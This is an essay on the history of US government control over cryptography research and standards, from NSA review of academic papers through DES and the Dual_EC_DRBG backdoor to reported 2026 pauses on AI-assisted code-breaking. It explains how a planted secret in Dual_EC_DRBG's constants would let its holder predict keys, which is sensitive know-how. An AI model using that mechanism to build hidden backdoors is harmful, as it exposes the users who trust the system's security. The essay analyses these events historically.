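Most academics needed research money, and much of it came from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Accounts differ on how the NSA first became involved. Pierce writes that in 1975 the agency tried to stop all NSF grants for cryptology, claiming that only the NSA had the authority to make them. In Wallerstein's milder version, a researcher with an NSF grant asked whether the NSA had such authority, and the NSF's lawyers found no basis for the idea. Both writers relied on NSF documents, so Wallerstein may be describing the same events more tactfully.

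In May 1977 two NSA representatives visited the NSF. A programme officer there agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment, on the condition that it give reasons if it advised against funding a project.

In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had concluded that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that the two researchers seek NSA funding instead. The *New York Times* ran the story on its front page on 27 August. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, called the story startling because mathematicians had until then escaped the government controls imposed on physicists since the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos.

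The NSA offered to take over all funding of unclassified cryptography, which would have let it put every proposal through a secrecy review. The White House eventually decided that the NSA and the National Science Foundation would both continue to fund the field.

The NSF approved Adleman's grant in December 1980 but added a clause requiring him to tell the NSF immediately about any result that might require classification, let it review the material, and hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same clause for Rivest, saying it was unnecessary because MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. This gave the NSA an early look but no realistic chance of stopping a paper, since the other experts had copies too. MIT and the NSF agreed on different wording, and Rivest received a grant in September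 1981.

Under the clause, researchers were the first to judge which results were dangerous. President Reagan extended this duty to grantees generally in an executive order of April 1982. Most grantees had no security clearance, so they had to guess which results would worry an agency that could not tell them what it knew.

### Inman's argument for restraint

In a public speech in early 1979, Inman argued for the NSA that published research on codes could alert a foreign government to flaws in its own, and that it might then replace codes the NSA was reading. He said research could also expose weaknesses in American codes or help other countries break them. According to Wallerstein, officials also worried that foreign governments would adopt published ciphers too strong for the NSA to break.

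A theoretical paper could shorten the life of military coding equipment that would take years to replace. In the early 1980s the NSA was working on equipment meant to stay in use through 2030, and some machines in service dated from shortly after the Second World War. Punishing the author after publication would not undo the harm, and Pierce notes that a trial might force the government to reveal even more than the paper had.

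The argument was plausible, but outsiders had almost no way to check it, because the NSA could not name the foreign codes it was reading without losing access to them. Many academics also suspected the agency's motives. Critics already believed it had helped to make the Data Encryption Standard, the government's new civilian cipher, just weak enough for its own codebreakers. Wallerstein concedes that too much secrecy about cryptography could itself harm national security, because banks and businesses needed good encryption to protect themselves from fraud and from foreign agents who might tamper with their data.

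Inman wanted a law, and the NSA drafted two versions, one that relied on review before publication and one that relied on criminal penalties afterwards. Both covered any publication "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security", and both would have made it a crime to publish a covered article without the NSA's licence. "Discernible" is a low standard, so an article that made a single foreign cipher slightly harder to read might have met it.

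### The Public Cryptography Study Group

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF funding. Two university chancellors, Werner Baum of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Ira Michael Heyman of Berkeley, co-chaired it. Professional societies nominated mathematicians and computer scientists, including Hellman, whose conference papers had prompted Meyer's warning, and Davida, who had received the secrecy order. The NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz, was also a member.

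None of the members sought a security clearance for the work, so they never saw the NSA's evidence. They agreed to assume, as a working hypothesis, that some restraint was needed. They first considered a compulsory system but rejected it, partly because they could not assess how much secrecy was needed and partly because they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary one. They also rejected the NSA's draft legislation and the use of the arms regulations against research papers.

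In 1981 the group recommended a trial of the following procedure:

1. The NSA consults the technical societies and decides which areas of research it wants to see.
2. It invites authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submit them to a journal.
3. It returns each manuscript promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wants, and explains them "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members and the president's science adviser appoints three.
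5. The author and the journal make the final decision. Nobody has to submit a paper or follow the advice.

The group first met in 1980, which the National Research Council gives as the start of the scheme. But the NSA's director did not send operating procedures to the American Mathematical Society until April 1982.

Davida cast the only dissenting vote and wrote a minority report against restraints of any kind. He objected that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working code systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be the first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that the government needed controls.

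Davida's fear that the voluntary system would become compulsory for cryptography never came true, but it was reasonable at the time. According to Pierce, the NSA responded to poor cooperation by threatening to enforce restrictive laws. In August 1982, three government departments also used the threat of the arms regulations to remove more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego.

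### How many papers the NSA reviewed

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the procedure and decided that two of them had implications for national security. Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction but does not say whether the authors cut passages, delayed publication or withdrew the papers.

The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the procedure remained in effect, that the NSA had made only a few requests for changes, and that there appeared to be no long-term chilling effect on research. For this judgement it cited a 1994 study, based only on unclassified sources, by the ACM, the main American society for computer scientists. The Council gave no new total.

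Pierce concluded in 1984 that the scheme had failed, quoting the journalist James Bamford's claim that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That is hard to reconcile with Wallerstein's count. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. If the 46 papers arrived in the year and a half after the group's recommendation, researchers submitted at least 30 percent of the field's papers from that period.

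However, MIT routinely sent its papers to the NSA anyway, and a few institutions like it could account for much of the total. The count is consistent with some researchers cooperating regularly and many others not taking part.

### The 1982 criteria and NSDD-189

Wallerstein's history appeared as an appendix to *Scientific Communication and National Security*, a 1982 report by a National Academies panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel was mainly concerned with the Soviet Union's acquisition of American technology. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all of these conditions:

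- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or any other friendly countries that could supply it have equally secure controls.

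Some research might meet all four conditions and still not justify classification. For such research, the panel suggested government contract terms that would give the funding agency 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript. The agency could not order changes, and the university would keep the right to publish.

Cryptography could easily meet the first three conditions, but the fourth was a serious obstacle because mathematicians need little equipment and able ones were working on codes in several countries. More generally, the panel concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage scientific work and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security.

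In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which set the policy for federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The results were to remain unrestricted to the maximum extent possible, and where national security required control, the government had to classify them. A particular official with legal authority had to make that decision under written rules, so an agency could no longer restrict results with a vague warning or an informal request attached to a grant.

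The directive made an exception for restrictions in existing statutes, so the export laws still applied. It also did not cover companies' proprietary research, which includes nearly all of what AI developers do today.

### Later failures with Shamir and Merkle

The next conflict over a patent came in January 1987, when the US Patent Office issued a secrecy order at the Army's request. The order covered a patent application by Shamir and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel for a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. The order required the inventors to warn every American who had seen the work that disclosing it could lead to prison.

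They had already presented it at conferences in several countries. None of the researchers was American, and they had done the work in Israel. Academics and journalists protested, and the Patent Office soon withdrew the order. Some cryptographers believed that the NSA had quietly helped to get it lifted.

Two years later Merkle, the former Stanford student, was working for Xerox and had written a paper on fast ciphers for use in software. Xerox sent the paper to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers had passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed government secrecy about cryptography, and Gilmore posted it to an internet discussion group in July 1989. Merkle published the work openly the following year. In 1991 Eli Biham and Shamir published an attack on one of the ciphers,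 so publication had helped expose a weakness that users needed to know about.

The NSA had anticipated this danger. In 1982 it was already unhappy that authors sent manuscripts to journals and to the agency at the same time, and it feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through the system. The review of Merkle's paper worked as the NSA would have wished. The agency saw the paper and objected, and Merkle's employer complied, but too many people already had copies.

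### Was voluntary review a cheap success or a failure?

Pierce and the National Research Council judged the scheme by different standards. Pierce asked whether it gave the NSA the uniform review the agency wanted, which no voluntary system could guarantee. The Council was more interested in the effect on academic research. The available evidence suggests that the scheme failed Pierce's test but passed the Council's. Pierce was also arguing for legislation, and a failed voluntary scheme supported that argument.

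Most researchers had little to lose by submitting a paper to the NSA. The journal would take its usual time anyway, and a researcher who had shown the NSA a manuscript had less reason to fear a later accusation under export law. The NSA also made its first grants for unclassified research in 1982, which gave some academics a reason to stay on good terms with it. But the NSA was much more likely to ask someone to keep quiet if they had discovered a powerful attack on a widely used cipher, so researchers with the most sensitive results had the strongest reason not to submit them. The two objections out of 46 submissions are therefore weak evidence of how often cryptography research was dangerous.

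The NSA had its own reasons to object rarely. Every objection would make other researchers less willing to submit papers. The author would also learn from it which passage mattered, and perhaps get a hint of what the NSA could already do. The small number of objections may therefore reflect the agency's caution as much as the harmlessness of the papers.

The count leaves out projects that researchers dropped for fear that the NSA would control them, and nobody can tell how many there were. Pierce mentions a scientist who turned down an NSF grant for this reason, and a committee of the American Association of University Professors protested against the restrictions.

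The benefits are just as hard to find. Researchers had published the main ideas of public-key cryptography before the scheme existed. The best-known paper that the NSA asked an author's employer to withhold became public anyway. The agency may have kept other dangerous results quiet without outsiders knowing, but there is little public evidence that it did.

Pierce also compared the scheme with earlier American attempts at voluntary censorship. In the First World War, newspapers that had not joined the government's programme printed the information that others withheld. A 1954 attempt to stop businesses from sending unclassified strategic data abroad also mostly failed. Voluntary censorship worked much better in the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code listing the kinds of military information to withhold. The precise list made it easier to comply, and presumably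 it also helped that most editors supported the war. The NSA made its requests in the 1980s without such a war, and it could not always explain them.

Voluntary review certainly took little effort, and it calmed a public fight the NSA had been losing. Its most reliable benefit was probably early notice. If a paper revealed a weakness in an American code, the NSA could start replacing the code before publication, whether or not the author agreed to any changes.

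Wallerstein doubted that the model would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography was a tiny field, most of its researchers worked with one another, and few of their papers caused problems. The NSA used cryptography itself and had the expertise to judge a manuscript. Other fields had far more papers and no agency that could assess them so well.

### The NSA's reported limits on AI research in 2026

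By 2026 the leading AI developers were in a position to produce the blockbuster result that the NSA had feared in 1982. In private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration then asked them to pause the work, which some intelligence officials feared China might steal. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

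The NSA was also considering longer-term rules, according to a Reuters story citing two unnamed people, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and that Google had nearly stopped its cryptography research in November. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intended the proposals as formal requirements or who would enforce them. The table compares the new proposals with the 1981 scheme.

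| | Voluntary review from 1981 | Proposals reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the NSA sees first | Manuscripts, at the same time as journals | Significant findings from AI-assisted code-breaking, before anyone outside the company |
| Who may do the research | Anyone | For sensitive work in the AI industry, people with US security clearances |
| Limits on research tools | None | Steps to stop commercial users of AI models from finding weaknesses in encryption |
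| Freedom to refuse | Authors and journals could ignore the advice | Unclear, though three companies have already paused at the NSA's request |
| Appeal | A committee of five, with three members from outside the NSA's control | None reported |

Accounts of the pause differ in how much force they attribute to the NSA. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) says the agency "directed" the companies to limit their research, under legal authority that remains unclear. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the NSA has already shut the research down. VandeHei and Reuters both describe a request, which is the better-supported version. The NSA rejected the criticism on 8 December, as Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

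OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government had correctly decided that it should determine "who sees what when". VandeHei also considered the companies' cooperation with the government smart and proactive. There is a reasonable case for this view, since a company that stops looking for an attack creates nothing for China to steal, and the delay gives banks and governments more time to move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption that the announced weaknesses do not affect.

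Critics replied that the restrictions would weaken American defences. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that if researchers cannot look for weaknesses, consumers, businesses and the government will be more exposed to attack. Geller (2026) found the same objection among leading companies and independent experts in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

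The Corson panel's fourth condition applies here too. Controls on American research make most sense while the United States is the only source of the knowledge, or while its allies guard it equally well. If Chinese developers are about three months behind, a two-month pause uses up most of the lead.

The treatment of foreign researchers is also a problem again. In 1987 the Patent Office tried to stop Israelis from discussing work they had done in Israel. In 2026, one of the Reuters sources said, some non-American cryptographers could lose the right to see their own work if it were classified. Companies that employ foreign experts would need exemptions or have to reserve important research for American staff.

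A bigger change is that the NSA now wants to intervene during the research. Under the 1981 scheme, academics could research freely, and the dispute was over who else would learn what they found. A pause in research prevents even the company from finding a weakness that its customers may need to fix.

Restricting access to tools has also become a way to control research. Cryptographers in 1981 could do much of their work on paper, but those who now rely on a company's AI model can lose the ability to do theirs if the company blocks questions about encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have already restricted their customers in this way. An academic whom the government forbids to publish can argue that the ban violates free speech. That argument is harder to make against a company that declines to provide a service, unless the government forced it to decline.

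AI companies also have much more to lose than the professors did. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, so a developer that defies the NSA over cryptography may worry about its next product. A public row ended the 1978 secrecy orders within months, but the 2026 talks stayed secret for months. According to Soghoian, the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. A request can therefore have nearly the force of an order when its recipients depend on the government, as in the 1980s, when Xerox withheld Merkle's paper for much the same reason.

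## What did secrecy cost the agencies that vouched for encryption?

While the NSA was trying to hold back other people's papers, it was advising NIST on the encryption that American civilians should use. Banks and software makers trusted that encryption partly because the two agencies vouched for it, and the agencies kept some of their reasons secret. With the Data Encryption Standard (DES), they were hiding a strength, but with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator, the NSA was almost certainly hiding a backdoor for itself. The discovery damaged NIST's reputation and helped get two NSA ciphers rejected in 2018, even though nobody had publicly broken them.

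### The secret tables and the short key

NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, asked for a civilian cipher in 1973 and again in 1974. IBM submitted one, NIST consulted the NSA about it, and in 1977 the government adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). NIST published every step of the cipher, which scrambles 64 bits of text at a time in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of the key and then uses eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, to replace groups of six bits with groups of four. The S-boxes are the only part that an attacker could not undo with simple algebra, so a flaw in them would ruin the cipher.

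IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen the numbers in the tables. It told a workshop in September 1977 that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information and that the agency had asked IBM not to discuss this, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978).

Outside mathematicians therefore looked for clues in the tables themselves. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* describes two of these attempts. A team at Bell Laboratories said the tables might contain trapdoors, or secret ways in. The Lexar report found some structures that must have been added to strengthen the cipher and others that seemed to weaken it, but warned that people easily see patterns in random data. The suspicion continued even after the NSA revealed several of the design criteria at the 1977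 workshop.

Critics also objected to the length of the key. The DES key had only 56 bits, while IBM's earlier cipher, Lucifer, had a 128-bit key, and each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. The Wikipedia article *Data Encryption Standard* quotes a passage from an NSA history, according to which the agency tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) that he knew of no technical reason for the cut to 56 bits, since a 64-bit version would have run just as fast. Steven Lipner of Microsoft noted in the same review that a shorter key than Lucifer's made the cipher easier to build with 1970s chips.

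At a workshop in August 1976, most participants thought a machine for trying every key would take two to ten years to build and cost $10 million to $12 million. It would then need six months to ten years to try them all. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key in a day.

In April 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence released a short public summary of a classified study. The study found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, had "indirectly assisted" with the tables, and had not tampered with the design. Most of the scientists consulted thought the DES would protect unclassified data for at least five to ten years. The public could not check these findings because the study was secret. The summary seems to have played down the NSA's role. According to the agency's own history, it worked closely with IBM to strengthen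 the tables. The summary also did not mention that the NSA had wanted a 48-bit key.

### The attack that the tables resisted

The explanation for the tables began to emerge in 1990, when Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, published a new kind of attack. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Both messages in a pair go through the same key, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them:

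(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

Here *a* and *b* are parts of the two messages, *k* is part of the key, and ⊕ marks the positions where two strings of bits differ. The attacker can then follow the difference from round to round without knowing the key. If a table turns one difference into another unusually often, the attacker can predict a pattern across many rounds and use the message pairs that fit it to work out parts of the key. Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer.

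The full 16 rounds resisted the attack much better. Biham and Shamir later estimated that they would need about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted on the target's own machine. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, then revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the IBM team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it.

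One of the team's rules ensured that an attacker's prediction would hold at most one time in four at each table the difference passed through. Other rules forced the difference to spread through an average of at least 1.6 tables per round, so an attacker who had to predict 12 rounds would face at least 20 tables. If the tables behave independently, the chance of the whole prediction holding is at most (1/4)^20, or about one in a trillion.

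Coppersmith explained that IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because publishing the rules would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. The secret lasted about 16 years. In that time, designers elsewhere built ciphers without knowing about the danger. One of these, FEAL, from the Japanese company NTT, was broken by attacks of this kind. De Meyer and Vaudenay point out in *DES S-box Generator* that even Coppersmith's 1994 paper did not explain how the designers had generated the tables.

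The critics were right about the key length, which was public, but mostly wrong about the tables because they had to guess what the tables were for. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who also took part in the review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, estimated when a 56-bit key stopped being enough. NIST decided in 2013 that 80 bits of security were no longer enough. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the 24-bit difference corresponds to 36 years, so 56 bits stopped being enough in 1977, the year the government adopted the DES.

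### How Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a way in

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, which they usually get from a generator. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses it to calculate a stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the numbers that follow, including future keys.

Dual_EC_DRBG used two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a way of adding points on such a curve, and multiplying a point by *s* means adding it to itself *s* times. In simplified form, the generator worked like this:

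1. It multiplied *Q* by the state *s* and released most of the digits of the result, *sQ*.
2. It multiplied *P* by *s* and used *sP* to set the next state.

Working backwards from *sQ* to *s* is practically impossible. But suppose the person who supplied the points had picked a secret number *d* and made *P* equal to *dQ*. To everyone else, *P* and *Q* would look like two ordinary points, but that person could multiply the released point by *d* and get *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which gives the next state. The most common version held back only 16 of the point's 256 bits, so the attacker would have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

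The NSA supplied the points *P* and *Q*. When NIST staff asked in October 2004 where the points came from, they were told the NSA had said not to discuss it. The agency also told NIST that it had generated them in a secure, classified way. By 2005, members of the financial-industry committee drafting the standard knew that such points could hide a backdoor, and a patent application filed that January described how.

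According to Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, the international standards body ISO approved the generator in November 2005. NIST followed in 2006, although researchers had shown that the output was not quite random. NIST could have fixed this by having the generator discard more bits, which would also have made the backdoor impractical to use, but it accepted the NSA's claim that the fix was unnecessary.

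In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson warned a cryptography conference about a possible back door in the generator, and Schneier repeated the warning in *Wired* that November. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the generator. The reply was probably sincere, but if the number existed, only the NSA was likely to have evidence of it. NIST let companies generate their own points, but it recommended the NSA's, and a company that wanted official validation for a product had to include them.

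### The 2013 disclosures and NIST's review

In September 2013 the press published documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Other Snowden documents showed that the NSA considered ISO's approval of the generator a success, according to a Reuters report that iTnews published as *NSA backs down in encryption row*. Reuters had also found that the US government paid the security company RSA $10 million to include the generator in a software kit.

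Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft standard. The NSA has declined to discuss it, so the evidence of a deliberate backdoor is circumstantial. But Felten thought a backdoor highly likely, and Rivest, co-inventor of RSA encryption, called it almost certain.

In 2014, NIST's advisory committee asked seven outside experts, including Felten and Rivest, to review the agency's standards work. NIST staff told them candidly what had gone wrong. Nobody at NIST had been an expert on elliptic curves, so the staff deferred to the NSA. They had asked whether they thought the generator had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to approve a generator that could have one.

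The experts did not see everything, because the NSA was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST for release. Preneel therefore felt unable to say whether NIST had been complicit or merely negligent. Felten believed NIST had acted in good faith.

In July 2014 the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology asked NIST to:

- develop its standards openly, keep better records, and hold public competitions where appropriate
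- hire more cryptographers and make more use of outside experts
- make sure that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary
- review the requirement to consult the NSA, and seek changes where it limited NIST's independence

Some of the experts wanted to go further. Lipner proposed banning secret components and constants whose origin nobody could explain. If the NSA had done a classified evaluation of a standard, he wanted NIST to publish an unclassified one that agreed with it. Rivest suggested asking the NSA whether any other NIST standard would be unacceptable if everyone knew what the agency knew. If the NSA refused to answer, he would treat every standard it had significantly shaped as tainted unless someone could prove that standard secure.

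NIST (2015) responded that it had put another $6 million into this work and would publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It was also revising its agreement with the NSA. The 1989 version had required a joint group to review NIST's security techniques before the public saw them, and had put any disputed decision on hold until the two agencies settled it. The 2010 version kept the review but no longer put disputed decisions on hold.

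Rivest thought that the generator might have done little harm to users, because few had probably relied on it, but that it had considerably damaged NIST's credibility. Suspicion spread to other standards, including a set of elliptic curves that NIST recommended for digital signatures, whose starting values the NSA had also supplied. Felten knew of no evidence that the curves were weak, but he couldn't rule out a weakness, and he advised NIST to generate new ones in public.

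### ISO's refusal of Simon and Speck

In 2013, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices with little computing power. The American delegation proposed them to ISO in 2014. According to iTnews, experts from several countries complained that the designers had not published a peer-reviewed analysis, that there was no clear need for the ciphers, and that academics had partly succeeded in finding weaknesses.

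Many of them also distrusted the NSA because of Dual_EC_DRBG. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, said, "I don't trust the designers." Christian Wenzel-Benner, a German delegate, asked how companies could rely on a source that had compromised an ISO standard only a few years earlier.

The NSA replied that it had developed the ciphers to protect government equipment and said "we firmly believe they are secure." In 2017 it gave delegates a 22-page explanation of the design and dropped the weakest versions. The explanation did not satisfy the critics, who wanted to know how the agency had chosen the number of rounds. More rounds make a cipher safer but slower. The NSA said that, on average, about 30 percent of its ciphers' rounds were beyond the reach of the best attacks. Critics used the agency's own figures to calculate a margin of no more than about 18 percent for Speck. Delegates also asked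 whether the NSA knew of any attacks that academics had not yet published, and its representatives refused to answer.

In early 2018, 14 countries voted for the ciphers and eight against, just short of the two-thirds that ISO usually treats as consensus. At a meeting that April, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The working group said it did not have enough information to be confident in the ciphers, though it was not judging them insecure.

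Distrust clearly mattered, but Dual_EC_DRBG was not the only cause of the resistance. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, said that trust in the US government's participants was "now non-existent". But a company that refused to explain its design would probably have met resistance too, and Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive division, said there were legitimate questions about whether anyone needed the ciphers.

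ISO's refusal was also limited to one standard. In November 2018 it published other standards that use Simon and Speck to protect radio tags, the small chips that companies use to track goods. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* welcomed these and said the agency "stands firmly behind" the ciphers. A different ISO committee was responsible for the tag standards, and ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon one again in April 2024.

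### Why outsiders couldn't tell the two cases apart

To outsiders, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG looked much alike. The government published both designs, refused to explain some of the numbers in them, and assured users that they were safe. Explaining the DES tables would have revealed a powerful attack technique, while honestly explaining the Dual_EC_DRBG constants *P* and *Q* would presumably have revealed a backdoor.

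Suppose a bank believes that one in twenty unexplained government designs has a hidden weakness. If the NSA is as likely to refuse to explain a sound design as a weakened one, the bank learns nothing from a refusal and should still put the risk at one in twenty. It has to rely on the agency's reputation. If it then learns that the NSA has hidden a weakness in one design, it should raise its estimate for every unexplained NSA design, including those that have no hidden weakness. Simon and Speck may well have been sound designs that were distrusted for this reason.

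Outsiders have good reason to be suspicious when an agency could easily prove its honesty but doesn't. The NSA could have generated *P* and *Q* by a public random procedure, which would have ruled out a planted secret without revealing anything it had a legitimate reason to protect. IBM had no equally easy way to justify the DES tables without giving away the attack.

### Checking a claim about an AI model

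A state evaluator that withholds its prompts, software and logs leaves readers with a similar problem, because they cannot tell whether it is protecting a dangerous method or hiding a poor test. If the model's weights are public, as Kimi K3's are, other testers can download it and run their own tests. These are better at exposing false reassurance than false alarms. If the evaluator says that a model cannot take over a company network and someone else gets it to do so, the evaluator was wrong. But if the evaluator says that the model can and others fail to reproduce the result, they may just have used worse prompts.

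Customers can test a closed model after its release, but usually only with its safeguards on, and the developer may have changed it since the official test. Before release, nobody can repeat the test without the developer's permission. The evaluator's word matters most at this stage, because officials and the developer are still deciding whether to release the model.

A late explanation is also less useful for AI models than it was for ciphers. The DES remained in use for more than 25 years, long enough for researchers to rediscover the secret attack and for IBM to explain itself. Developers replace AI models within months, so an explanation 13 years late would be mainly of historical interest.

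The comparison is also weaker because companies that used Dual_EC_DRBG with the NSA's points made themselves vulnerable by following official advice, while a misleading AI evaluation doesn't add a flaw to anyone's system. A misleading evaluation may still leave people unprepared for an attack or frightened of a harmless model.

The conflicts of interest seen with encryption also arise in AI evaluation. Ellen Richey of Visa, another of the 2014 experts, argued that the NSA's two missions create an appearance of impropriety even if nobody does anything wrong. The 2026 executive order gives the NSA a leading role in the classified benchmark of AI hacking ability, and the agency could want to keep quiet about an ability it hoped to use against foreign computers. CAISI, which is part of NIST, has reportedly halted publication, which leaves outsiders even less to check.

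### Did users have anywhere else to go?

There is a good case that secrecy did the agencies very little harm. Despite the suspicion, the DES became the usual way to encrypt commercial data. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it, according to the National Research Council. Federal agencies have to follow NIST's standards, so companies that sell to them have a strong reason to do the same, whatever they think of the NSA. NIST also kept its role as a leading standards body after 2013.

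But widespread use of the DES doesn't show that people trusted the NSA, because users kept the cipher even when the agency wanted them to replace it. In the mid-1980s the NSA announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and promote secret designs of its own. Banks and other industries worried about the cost of switching. Congress responded in 1987 by giving NIST responsibility for civilian standards, and NIST renewed the DES the following year.

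When users did have a choice, they often rejected the agencies' standards. In the 1990s NIST adopted a digital signature method designed by the NSA, and industry almost universally chose RSA instead. NIST also adopted a telephone encryption standard that let the government recover users' keys, although nearly all the written comments opposed it, and the private sector rejected that too. Users had reasons besides distrust. RSA could also encrypt messages, which the NSA's method could not, and few customers want a telephone that lets the government decrypt their calls.

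NIST also regained some of its authority by working more openly. It chose the replacement for the DES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, through an international competition in which outside cryptographers tried to break every candidate. Preneel wrote that this and a later competition had raised confidence in NIST before the Dual_EC_DRBG scandal. Although the lack of alternatives explains much of the early success of the DES, it doesn't explain why trust in NIST grew after it became more open.

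State evaluators compete with private testers and other governments' institutes on models that anyone can test, but they have few competitors, and sometimes none, on unreleased models. An evaluator with exclusive access could lose the public's trust while developers kept submitting models and ministers kept quoting its results. The loss of trust would still do damage if, for instance, the people who run hospital or bank networks didn't act on its urgent warnings.

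## Can an official warning work when its evidence is withheld?

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on the HAWK signature scheme, along with code that let anyone check it, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. In December US agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption already in use, but did not name the algorithms. Several companies then announced they would move to post-quantum cryptography much sooner than planned. The warning also led to rumours and contradictory news reports, some of which the agencies could have prevented without revealing anything about the attack.

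### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a NIST standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack on it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised on organising the work.

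The attack uses a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. Earlier researchers had shown that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but nobody knew whether HAWK had one that an attacker could find. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. The designers could have restored the security by doubling the key size, but HAWK would have lost much of its appeal.

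Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of the paper to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the paper with demonstration code and announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list. Sceptics could run the code and see whether it recovered a key, so they didn't have to trust the company.

The working demonstration probably mattered as much as the openness, because outsiders can check running code in an afternoon. Checking a published mathematical argument takes much longer. On the same day, Anthropic published an attack on a weakened version of the Advanced Encryption Standard. The attack needs far too many steps for anyone ever to run it, and two of the company's researchers spent nearly a month checking that it was correct.

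Being open about the attack also did little harm, because no product used HAWK. Criminals had nothing to break into, and nobody had to replace any equipment. Anthropic recognised that a model might later find a weakness that put real systems at immediate risk. It asked what researchers should do in that case, and suggested that universities, governments and industry would have to work out the answer together.

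### From 30 November to 5 December

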